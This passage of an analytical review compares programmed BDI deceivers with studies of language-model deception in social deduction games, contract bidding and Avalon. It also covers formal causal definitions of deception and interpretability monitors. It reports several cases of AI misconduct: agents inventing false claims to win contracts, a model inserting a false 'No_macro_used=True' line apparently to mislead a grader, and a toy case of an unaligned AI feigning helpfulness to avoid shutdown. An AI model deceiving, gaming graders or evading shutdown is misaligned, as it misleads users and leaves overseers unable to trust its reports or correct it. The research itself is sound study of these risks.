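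Gemini classified 98% of nearly 35,000 utterances as directives, such as proposals about where to look next. Assertions made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. If these classifications are right, a FIPA-style rule requiring agents to believe what they assert would apply to almost nothing an impostor says, and would not cover a proposal to vote out an innocent player.

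The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks. Gemini labelled the utterances three times and gave the same label each time in only 40.9% of cases. If every run had labelled 98% as directives, the three runs would have agreed on at least 94%, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer as directives.

The deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% identical across the three runs. Milkowski and Weninger report that equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, made up 91.2% of deceptive utterances. Falsification made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and Gemini couldn't classify the rest. None of these types of deception predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises falsehoods but not evasive answers, and that impostors use vagueness more to defend themselves than to win. Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out (a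 correlation of 0.57), which they interpret as a response to social pressure. Longer games could explain at least part of this correlation, since each expulsion requires a meeting at which every surviving agent can speak.

A more basic problem is that the published categories don't include honest speech. Equivocation dominated among crewmates as well as impostors, and since crewmates have no secret role to protect, much of this vagueness may just be Llama 3.2's usual style. A vague statement can also be a lie. In one of the study's examples of equivocation, a player says it was near a room but didn't really see what happened, which would be a lie if that player were the killer.

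Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, got nearly the opposite result from a three-dimensional version of the game built in Minecraft. Two of the authors studied 48 game logs and drew up a list of 23 deceptive acts, 12 of them verbal. A language model then counted these acts in 192 games, which GPT-4.1-mini or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B played. Adding up the published counts gives the following shares of verbal deception:

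| | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | none |

Differences between the models may explain some of this, and so may the prompts, since half of the Minecraft impostor set-ups included worked examples of deceptive tactics. The coding schemes probably matter at least as much. Eight of the 12 verbal acts on the Minecraft list are falsifications, such as inventing an alibi or an eyewitness report, and hedged speech counts as concealment. Neither study is enough to conclude that language models in general prefer one kind of deception. The Minecraft result is closer to what Morrison and colleagues found in people's deceptive messages.

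Neither study found that talk decided many games. In Minecraft, impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and then running away (0.41), and less strongly with accusing someone else (0.16). The larger figures are unsurprising because impostors win by killing, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these acts may reflect competent play more than deception. Pretending to do a crewmate's tasks is more clearly deceptive. In a larger tournament among 12 models, the three most successful impostors did this 12.6 times per game, and the three least successful did it 1.9 times.

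### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In the published example, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. Each bidder's prompt contains a private profile with its true costs, skills and schedule. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, which compares each statement with the speaker's profile. The auditor's judgments agreed well with those of two human experts on 50 sessions.

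The profile is the nearest thing to a belief base in these experiments. A bidder that promises 14 days when its profile gives a minimum of 21 contradicts information it was told to treat as true. This is close to a lie in the Jason sense, provided the model took the profile into account.

After a session, the agent wrote a reflection on why it had won or lost and then revised its own instructions. It did this once. The table gives the results before and after the revision for agents whose prompts neither allowed nor forbade deception.

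| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

Ying and colleagues' agents were already making false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they revised their strategies. Revision made these claims more frequent, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously when agents revise their strategies under competition.

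The gains in contracts are hard to interpret. The "before" figures come from contests in which each bidder spoke only once, so the share of sessions containing a false claim should equal the share of turns containing one, but the table shows large gaps between the two. In those contests, the two bidders' win rates never add up to more than 20%, although the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. Each agent also rewrote its whole strategy, so some of the improvement may have come from better sales talk.

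The comparison with honest agents has a similar weakness. In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios, some agents were advised not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every contract, and about 40% of turns contained a false claim. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral advice. Ying and colleagues describe this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so these agents were making more false claims in fewer turns. Their finding that honest strategies transfer poorly to new scenarios is therefore about agents that were told to be honest but still made false claims.

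### Reading intent from written reflections

A false claim could also come from a mistake, such as misreading the schedule. To rule this out, Ying and colleagues sorted the agents' written reflections by whether they chose deception, refined it or gave it up. Under neutral advice, Gemini chose deception in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%. Under advice to deceive, Kimi refined its deception in 90% of cases. These figures cover three models in ten scenarios, and the prompts had already stated that the agents could misrepresent themselves.

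The reflections are better evidence about an agent's next session than about its last one. The agent writes each reflection after the event, when asked to analyse the outcome, so its explanation may not describe what produced the false claim. But the reflection also serves as a plan, because it shapes the instructions that the agent follows next. If the agent is newly instructed to promise delivery in 14 days whatever the true schedule, and then makes that promise, a researcher could delete the instruction, run the contest again and see whether the promise disappears, much as one could delete a plan from a Jason program. Ying and colleagues report no such test, but their design makes one possible.

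They also asked agents whether they had deceived anyone, and compared the answers with the auditor's. After neutral or honest advice, the agents admitted to everything the auditor had flagged. After advice to deceive, Gemini admitted to 67% and Qwen to 70%. Ying and colleagues call the first result perfect self-awareness and the second self-deception, but both labels overstate the findings. Nearly every session contained a false claim, so an agent that always answered yes would also have admitted to everything flagged. The advice to deceive described deception as an authorised business tactic, which may have changed what the agents were willing to call deception. In one reflection, Kimi conceded that it had given misleading information but classed it as bluffing, a normal part of bargaining, as many human negotiators would without deceiving themselves.

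### A detector trained on deception written to order

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided beforehand what each speaker would be doing, so they didn't have to work it out afterwards. AVCORP is a collection of 5,000 utterances from 250 games of Avalon, in which two Evil players secretly sabotage the missions of three Good ones. Its definition of deception is nearly the same as the one in the Jason models. It sorts speech into 37 tactics, drawn from Information Manipulation Theory 2, Interpersonal Deception Theory, truth-default theory and philosophical work on lying and bullshit.

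The tactics fill a four-by-four grid. The rows describe whether the speaker treats the truth openly, selectively or carelessly, or asserts falsehoods. The columns describe the speaker's social goal, which may be cooperative, defensive, opportunistic or adversarial. Bullshitting, for example, is careless and opportunistic. "Truthful misdirection" is open and adversarial, as when a seller mentions that a car has had only one owner to keep the buyer from asking about its brakes.

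For most of the dialogue, a program first fixed the roles, teams, votes and the result of every mission. The pipeline then gave each player a tactic and a skill level, and GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a line to match. This process produced 3,900 of the 4,000 utterances with tactic labels. The labels are therefore unusually clean, but the players gained nothing by lying, because even a skilful lie could not change the votes or results. The speakers resemble the Jason selling plan that sends a false message without any model of the customer.

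Here the listener is the one who models other minds. One Good player, the Investigator, writes out its reasoning after each round. For every other player, it gives the case for and against their being Evil, a level of suspicion, and what it thinks that player believes. For strong suspects, it adds what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why. Ivan, the buyer in the 2019 model, never considers what Donald wants him to believe, or why. In one sample, a player deflects an accusation after a two-person mission fails, and the Investigator reasons that the player hopes ambiguity will delay the accusation.

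GPT-5.4 wrote these reasoning traces without seeing the roles, and the traces correctly named both Evil players in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. That figure overstates GPT-5.4's accuracy because a judging model that knew the roles helped select the traces. GPT-5.4 wrote two for each round, and when both met all the quality criteria (79% of pairs), the judging model kept the one closer to the truth.

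Saad and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25 and on 20 games between human players. The table gives the share of games in which each detector named exactly the two Evil players. For the trained models, it shows the result from the better of two reward schemes.

| Detector | AVCORP games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning only | 24% | 40% |
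| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning and tactics | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning | 64% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | — |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | — |

Matching Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive for such a small model, but it had the advantage of training on games from the same pipeline as the test games. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was only two games out of 25. On human games, training improved its round-by-round judgements, but its final verdicts were no better than those of the untrained model that wrote out only its reasoning. People presumably don't lie the way GPT-5.2 does when given a tactic. Both trained versions write out nested beliefs, so the comparison also doesn't show how much those beliefs contribute.

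A tactic label doesn't show whether a lie worked. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures what observing agents in Werewolf, a similar game, believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. This comes closer to the 2019 model's criterion for success.

### Adding explicit beliefs to a language model

If language-model agents lack a belief base, a designer can try to give them one. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in a cooperative game without deception. Three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a city, whose health falls when supplies run short. Some agents had to write down what the others were likely to do, which served as their theory of mind. Some had to write down their own beliefs about the game. A language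 model translated these beliefs into logic, and a solver checked them for contradictions. If it found any, the agent received an explanation and could try again, up to three times.

The additions helped some models and hurt others. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with both. Llama 3.1 8B did better with theory of mind alone, but got worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. GPT-4o did well with or without them. Weaker models often predicted their partners' actions wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kostka and Chudziak leave tests of statistical significance to future work, so the pattern may not hold.

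Ahn and colleagues ran a similar test on deceivers. In half of their 192 Minecraft games, a separate model kept an explicit, regularly updated record of what the impostors believed about each player. In the other half, impostors had only a plain list of recent events. The belief record gave no significant advantage, and impostors with the plain list tended to win slightly more often. In the programmed contests, by contrast, agents that modelled their opponents usually did better. This may be because a capable language model can work out much of what it needs from the list, so the record adds little and can introduce errors.

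These written beliefs also constrain the agent less than beliefs do in Jason, where they determine which plans can run. A language model receives its recorded beliefs as text and may ignore them or act against them. The solver doesn't prevent this, since it only checks whether the beliefs are consistent with each other and with the rules of the game. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes agents whose decisions pass through a belief state that a researcher can inspect, but the language model still makes part of the decision.

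### Planning another agent's false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can make someone hold a chosen belief, as the programmed deceivers do, but without verbal persuasion. For example, a model might be given the goal of making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It can then move people and objects between rooms to control what Liam sees. Some goals are second-order, such as giving one person a false belief about what another believes.

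Six models and a group of human participants attempted 600 tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on 350 of those 440, or 80%, and was the only model to beat the humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 209. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both models and people, which makes sense, because the planner has to keep the target from seeing the truth. The characters went wherever the model sent them and did not reason about why, so they were even easier to fool than the buyer in the 2018 program.

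Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about stories in which the same beliefs arise. GPT-5 succeeded at planning on 82% of the false-belief tasks where it had answered all the matching questions correctly, and on 73% of those where it hadn't. In the Jason dealer, answering questions and planning would both draw on the same `believes` entries and rules, so an error there would tend to cause failures in both. GPT-5's results show little sign of a single shared store, but they don't rule one out, since the errors could have arisen elsewhere, such as in keeping track of a long story.

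In these experiments, language-model agents do several things that Donald does. They make statements that contradict information they have, they do so more often when it serves a goal or when the prompt permits it, and they can arrange events so that a target ends up with a particular false belief. But in Slater and colleagues' tasks, the experimenters gave the agents the goal of creating that false belief, so success shows an ability but not a tendency to use it. In the bidding contests, the prompt supplied the goal of winning, and we can't tell from the outputs whether the agent represented the client's mind. The agent might promise 14 days because it predicted what the client would conclude, or because it habitually repeats the client's requirements as a sales pitch.

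A researcher can settle such questions about the Jason dealer by editing its beliefs and running it again. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this method is harder to use on a language model. A model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on context, and it readily starts role-playing when given a description of a situation. If a new prompt changes the answer, the experimenter may have changed what the model believes, prompted role-play or given the model a reason to mislead, and the output can be the same in all three cases.

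One way around this is to measure behaviour that doesn't depend on beliefs, such as how often a model's statements are false, or whether it acts differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it. In the bidding contests, another partial test could be to change the first bidder's profile so that it can build the shop in 14 days, and keep everything else the same. If the bidder makes the same promise in the same words, its true promise and its false one probably come from the same process, as with the car dealer's answers about the BMW. That result would show that the schedule made no difference to what the bidder said, but not whether the bidder had registered the schedule and disregarded it.

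## What explicit beliefs and goals supply, and what trained networks lack

An auditor can check whether the 2018 car dealer agent believed the Renault was unsafe by looking for `~safe(renault)` in its belief base. A programmer put that entry there. The programmer of a Jason-style deceiver also writes in a goal about what the target should believe, a model of how the target reasons, a vocabulary that both agents share, and a motive. A trained network has none of these labelled. Whether it has them in some other form is partly a question for experiments and partly a question of what we mean by "belief" and "goal".

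### What the programmer writes by hand

| Written into the dealer | What an auditor can learn from it | Nearest thing in a language-model dealer |
|---|---|---|
| `~safe(renault)`, stored apart from any message | Whether a message contradicts what the dealer believes | Text in the prompt, and whatever the network makes of it |
| A desire that the buyer believe it should buy | Whether the dealer was trying to change the buyer's mind | An instruction in the prompt, or a habit from training |
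| `believes(buyer, inference(buy(X), safe(X)))` | Why the dealer expected its answer to work | Internal representations of what others believe |
| The predicate `safe`, which both agents use | Whether belief, message and expected effect concern the same fact | Ordinary words, whose internal counterparts researchers have to find |
| The goal of selling the car | What the false belief was for | An instruction, or the rewards used in training |

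A statement can contradict an agent's belief only if the agent holds that belief separately from what it says. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe older knowledge-based programs as glass boxes with two services. *Tell* adds a statement to the program's store, and *Ask* queries the store, so a developer can trace an answer back to the entries behind it. They argue that a language model has no real *Tell*. If a user informs the model that Google has a new chief executive, it can use this for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old answer. Retraining can change the model permanently, but it costs much more. The weakness of glass-box programs is that somebody has to enter the knowledge by hand, and the program fails on anything they left out.

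The auditor can test what the goal does by deleting it and seeing whether the dealer stops lying. She can also delete an instruction to sell cars from a language model's prompt. But training may have given the model a tendency to agree with customers, and no line in the prompt corresponds to that tendency.

The shared vocabulary is easy to overlook. If someone replaced every predicate in both Jason agents with a random code, so that `safe` became `g47`, the sale would go through exactly as before. The auditor could still see that the dealer lied, because it holds `~g47(renault)` and sent `g47(renault)`, but she would no longer know what the lie was about. In a trained network, she has neither the readable names nor the separate compartments.

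The dealer has the goal of selling cars because a programmer wrote it in, so she learns from this motive at least as much about the programmer as about the dealer.

### Deceivers with their own reasons

Sarkadi's *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* proposes a framework for studying deception in mixed societies of people and machines. It focuses especially on "fully autonomous" deceptive agents, which form their own reasons and methods for deceiving. Such an agent has a deceptive motive and can work out how its messages will change other minds in a particular context. Sarkadi excludes chatbots that follow a deceptive script, as well as "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models that name in 2021 to suggest that they string words together without understanding them.

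The best argument for such a demanding standard is that it helps predict what the agent will do next. A script that tells every customer the brakes are new will say the same to a customer who wants a wreck for spare parts, and deleting the line fixes the problem. An agent that wants the sale and models its customers will tell that customer something else, and if we block one of its lies, it may find another. Simply calling both deceptive would hide the difference that matters most for stopping them.

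Sarkadi also wants to explain deception the way intelligence analysts do, by comparing rival accounts of a suspicious event and asking what caused the deception or could have prevented it. He notes that in research on people, relying on surface cues such as brief facial expressions detects deception only slightly better than chance, so these cues are a poor substitute for such analysis.

The 2018 dealer works out its answers from a model of the buyer, which a script doesn't do, but it didn't form its own motive. It therefore meets Sarkadi's general definition of a deceiver, which requires an intention and an ulterior goal, without being fully autonomous. I'm not sure the origin of the motive should matter so much, since a salesman who lies because his employer pays him commission is still a liar.

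The exclusion of language models is less well supported. A definition can't settle what a model represents internally, because that is a question of fact, and models have changed a great deal since 2021. A wiring diagram alone wouldn't settle it either. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, Sarkadi argues that explaining a cognitive function requires describing behaviour as well as neurons.

### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

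Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from behaviour, so that they can apply the same definitions to any system that makes decisions, including one that learned to make them. Their definitions come to this:

- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
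- An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. Had the effect already been achieved, it would have chosen differently.
- A signaller *deceives* a target about a statement if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement, the statement is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

One of their examples is a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller can defend or retreat, and the target, which sees only this choice, can attack or hold back. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. If the target attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaller earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. The target therefore sees every signaller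 defend and never attacks, which is the right choice in the 90% of cases where the signaller is strong.

When the signaller is weak, the target acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known the truth. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong, even though it might give this a probability of only 0.9. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the same test it doesn't believe that it is strong. It defends to prevent an attack, and all the conditions for deception hold. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball doesn't meet them, because he believes his own call.

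*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument for this approach. BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning, so they are unsuitable for judging what a trained system intends. Jason, for example, treats a stack of partly completed plans as an intention, which doesn't help in judging a system that has no such stack.

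Under their own test, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. When an agent acts for several outcomes, none of which is a sufficient reason alone, the test considers an alternative action that guarantees all of them together.

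The test works on observed behaviour only if the agent reliably adapts when adapting would benefit it, and adapts for no other reason. Ward and colleagues had already conceded in 2023 that behaviour may not be enough to determine an agent's beliefs and intentions.

### The same car, sold by two dealers

Suppose a Jason agent and a language model each sell the Renault to a buyer who cares only about safety. The Jason agent believes `~safe(renault)`. The language model's prompt contains an instruction to sell cars and an inspection report that lists failing brakes. Each tells the buyer that the car is safe, and the buyer pays. By the behavioural test, the buyer has a false belief in both cases, because it acts as though it knew the car was safe and would not have paid if it had known the car was unsafe.

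The Jason dealer's own belief is harder to classify. Its belief base contains the belief that the car is unsafe, so by that measure its answer is a lie. But it would have given the same answer whatever the entry was, so judged by this answer alone, it has no belief about the car's safety. The sale is still deception, because the behavioural definition requires only that the dealer not believe what it conveys. An answer that the 2018 program would class as bullshit also counts if it is false and the buyer acts on it. To distinguish a lie from bullshit, an observer would need another decision that depends on the belief, such as whether the dealer lets its own staff drive the Renault.

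Its intention is easy to test, because the auditor can guarantee the sale by adding one line to its model of the buyer:

```
believes(buyer, inference(buy(renault), ~safe(renault)))
```

This would describe a buyer who wants both a wreck for a film stunt and a safe car for everyday use. The dealer lied to make a sale, and both answers now lead to one, so it has no reason to prefer the false answer. Which answer it gives depends on the order in which Jason searches.

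To test the language model, the auditor could write the stunt into the conversation. If the model then readily mentions the brakes, it was probably calling the car safe in order to sell it. It would also have shown some understanding of how different buyers use the same information, which is part of what Sarkadi requires. If it keeps saying that the car is safe, the auditor can't tell whether it is agreeing with customers out of habit or wants the sale and hasn't noticed that telling the truth would now work just as well.

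Testing its belief is harder still. Ward and colleagues compare an agent's behaviour with what it would do if it knew the fact in question. With a language model, the auditor can only make the fact more prominent in the prompt, which may change more than the model's beliefs. A model that had overlooked the inspection report should correct itself when it sees a large warning about the brakes, but a dishonest model might also correct itself if it suspects a test.

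The formal conditions are also looser than the idea behind them, because they require an intention to influence the target's decision, not its belief. For example, a dealer might cut the Renault's price because the brakes are bad, without telling the buyer why. The buyer assumes the car is safe and buys it because of the low price. The conditions hold because the dealer intended the sale and the buyer has a false belief that the dealer doesn't share, even though the dealer didn't intend the discount to make the buyer believe anything about safety. Many people would call the silence deceptive, but the definition counts it as deception regardless of why the dealer kept quiet.

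An auditor who can't establish belief or intention can still ask whether the situation rewards deception. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to either. In its example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not. The human sees whether the AI helps people, then decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. It also gains 1 by acting according to its type and loses 1 by acting against it. An unaligned AI therefore gets 9 by helping and staying on, and −9 by refusing and being shut down, so it helps. It has an incentive to deceive because, if the human could see its type, the human would decide differently and the AI's behaviour would no longer influence that decision.

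They also prove that no agent has an incentive to signal something that the target already observes whenever it makes a decision. If a buyer reads the inspection report herself, for example, no dealer has an incentive to mislead her about its contents. However, the analysis assumes that each side responds in its own best interest, so it can show that an incentive to mislead exists, but not that a particular network has learned to act on it.

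### Looking for beliefs inside a network

A network processes text as lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a fact from those numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that did this with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The results suggest that the models represented where the chocolate was separately from where Maxi thought it was. A dealer needs the same distinction to represent `~safe(renault)` separately from `believes(buyer, safe(renault))`.

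The survey also reports that such representations become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The representation of the facts is fairly stable, but the representation of somebody else's belief can shift with irrelevant changes in wording. This is a problem for an auditor of deception, who needs to know what the dealer thinks the buyer believes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The experiment also treats a fact in a story as the model's own belief, though a model could track that fact without being committed to anything about the real world.

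Behavioural tests have similar problems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, while GPT-3.5 often failed when a small change to a story removed the false belief. Many errors came from misunderstanding the situation rather than failing to represent beliefs. In a Jason agent, these two faults would be in different entries or rules, so a programmer could tell them apart. Both models are old, and current ones match people on many of these tests. However, a model that correctly describes what someone believes doesn't always act on that description.

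A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in open-ended English. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes.

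The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their descriptions often contained false details about the text the model was reading. The descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on specifics, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable than those that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the descriptions against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, and they describe its true belief as unobservable.

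One of their cases resembles a programmed deception. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task but used one anyway and included the line `No_macro_used=True` in its script. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing like this in its output. The script contains the false statement whether or not these descriptions are accurate. If they are, the model also had a target in mind, an effect it expected the statement to have, and a motive.

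In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method confirmed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

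The Jason dealer always simulates the buyer before it sends a message, so looking at timing is reasonable. But the description tool reads only one layer of the network, about two-thirds of the way through, and could miss a plan represented elsewhere, so the timing evidence isn't conclusive. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary progress on a method that reads concepts at each of a model's intermediate layers.

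The nearest thing to editing a belief base was an experiment in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took a description of the model's activation at one point in the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. Odd answers then became much more common. This is a kind of temporary *Tell*, and it is stronger evidence than a probe gives that the model was using what the description reported, but it is much less precise than changing a line of Jason. The same method changed the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

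Some companies already use internal signals to monitor models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, and describes probes that detect that signal. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Even a perfect reward-hacking detector wouldn't show whether the model had represented anyone it might be fooling.

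*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and the company now uses this method in some of its working monitors. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They are needed partly because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

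If lies are rare, a monitor has to be very accurate to be useful on its own. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a deliberate lie, and a monitor catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. It will flag about 21 of every 1,000 answers, and only about one of those will be a lie. Real error rates may be higher or lower. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

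### Giving a language model a belief store

Because a network's beliefs are so hard to read, a designer might give it a separate, readable belief base. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, propose combining a language model with an explicit store of beliefs. The model would suggest what another agent believes or wants, and the store would record each suggestion with its evidence, uncertainty and history. This would reduce the work of entering knowledge by hand, make inconsistencies visible, and let decisions depend on a lasting model of the other agent. They present this as a promising direction and don't report a test.

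How much an auditor gains from a belief store depends on how the system uses it. In the simplest design, a language-model dealer writes its beliefs to a file that nothing else uses. The same model produces the file and the sales talk, so an entry such as `safe(renault)` is another statement by the dealer, and the auditor has no more reason to trust it than the buyer had to trust the sales talk.

In another design, the program puts the file into the dealer's next prompt, where it can influence what the dealer does. The auditor can test whether it does by changing an entry and running the conversation again. An entry about the buyer is a better choice than `~safe(renault)`, which even the 2018 Jason dealer doesn't use when picking an answer. If she changes the buyer's recorded preference from a fast car to a slow one and the language model still praises the car's speed, it probably isn't using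 its record of the buyer. She should also remove any other evidence of the buyer's preference from the conversation, since the model could be relying on that instead.

The store constrains the language model more strongly if ordinary program code blocks any claim that doesn't follow from it. This check applies even if the model doesn't follow its prompt. But the model writes in English, so another component has to determine whether "you'll have no trouble with this one" means `safe(renault)`. Mirsky and colleagues similarly note that when a system extracts arguments from text and then evaluates them formally, any guarantee depends on the extraction being accurate and complete. Like a sincerity check added to Jason, this check would also still allow true but misleading claims.

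Who writes the entries also matters. If the garage's inspection system records the state of the brakes and the language model can't alter the record, the auditor can find false claims by comparing the record with everything the dealer said about the brakes. She can do this without knowing what the model believed, and it may be all the buyer needs. To learn whether a false claim came from a misreading, a habit or a plan, she would still have to vary the conversation and examine the model's activations. If descriptions of those activations repeatedly mentioned bad brakes while the model's own file listed the car as safe, she would have good reason to distrust the file.
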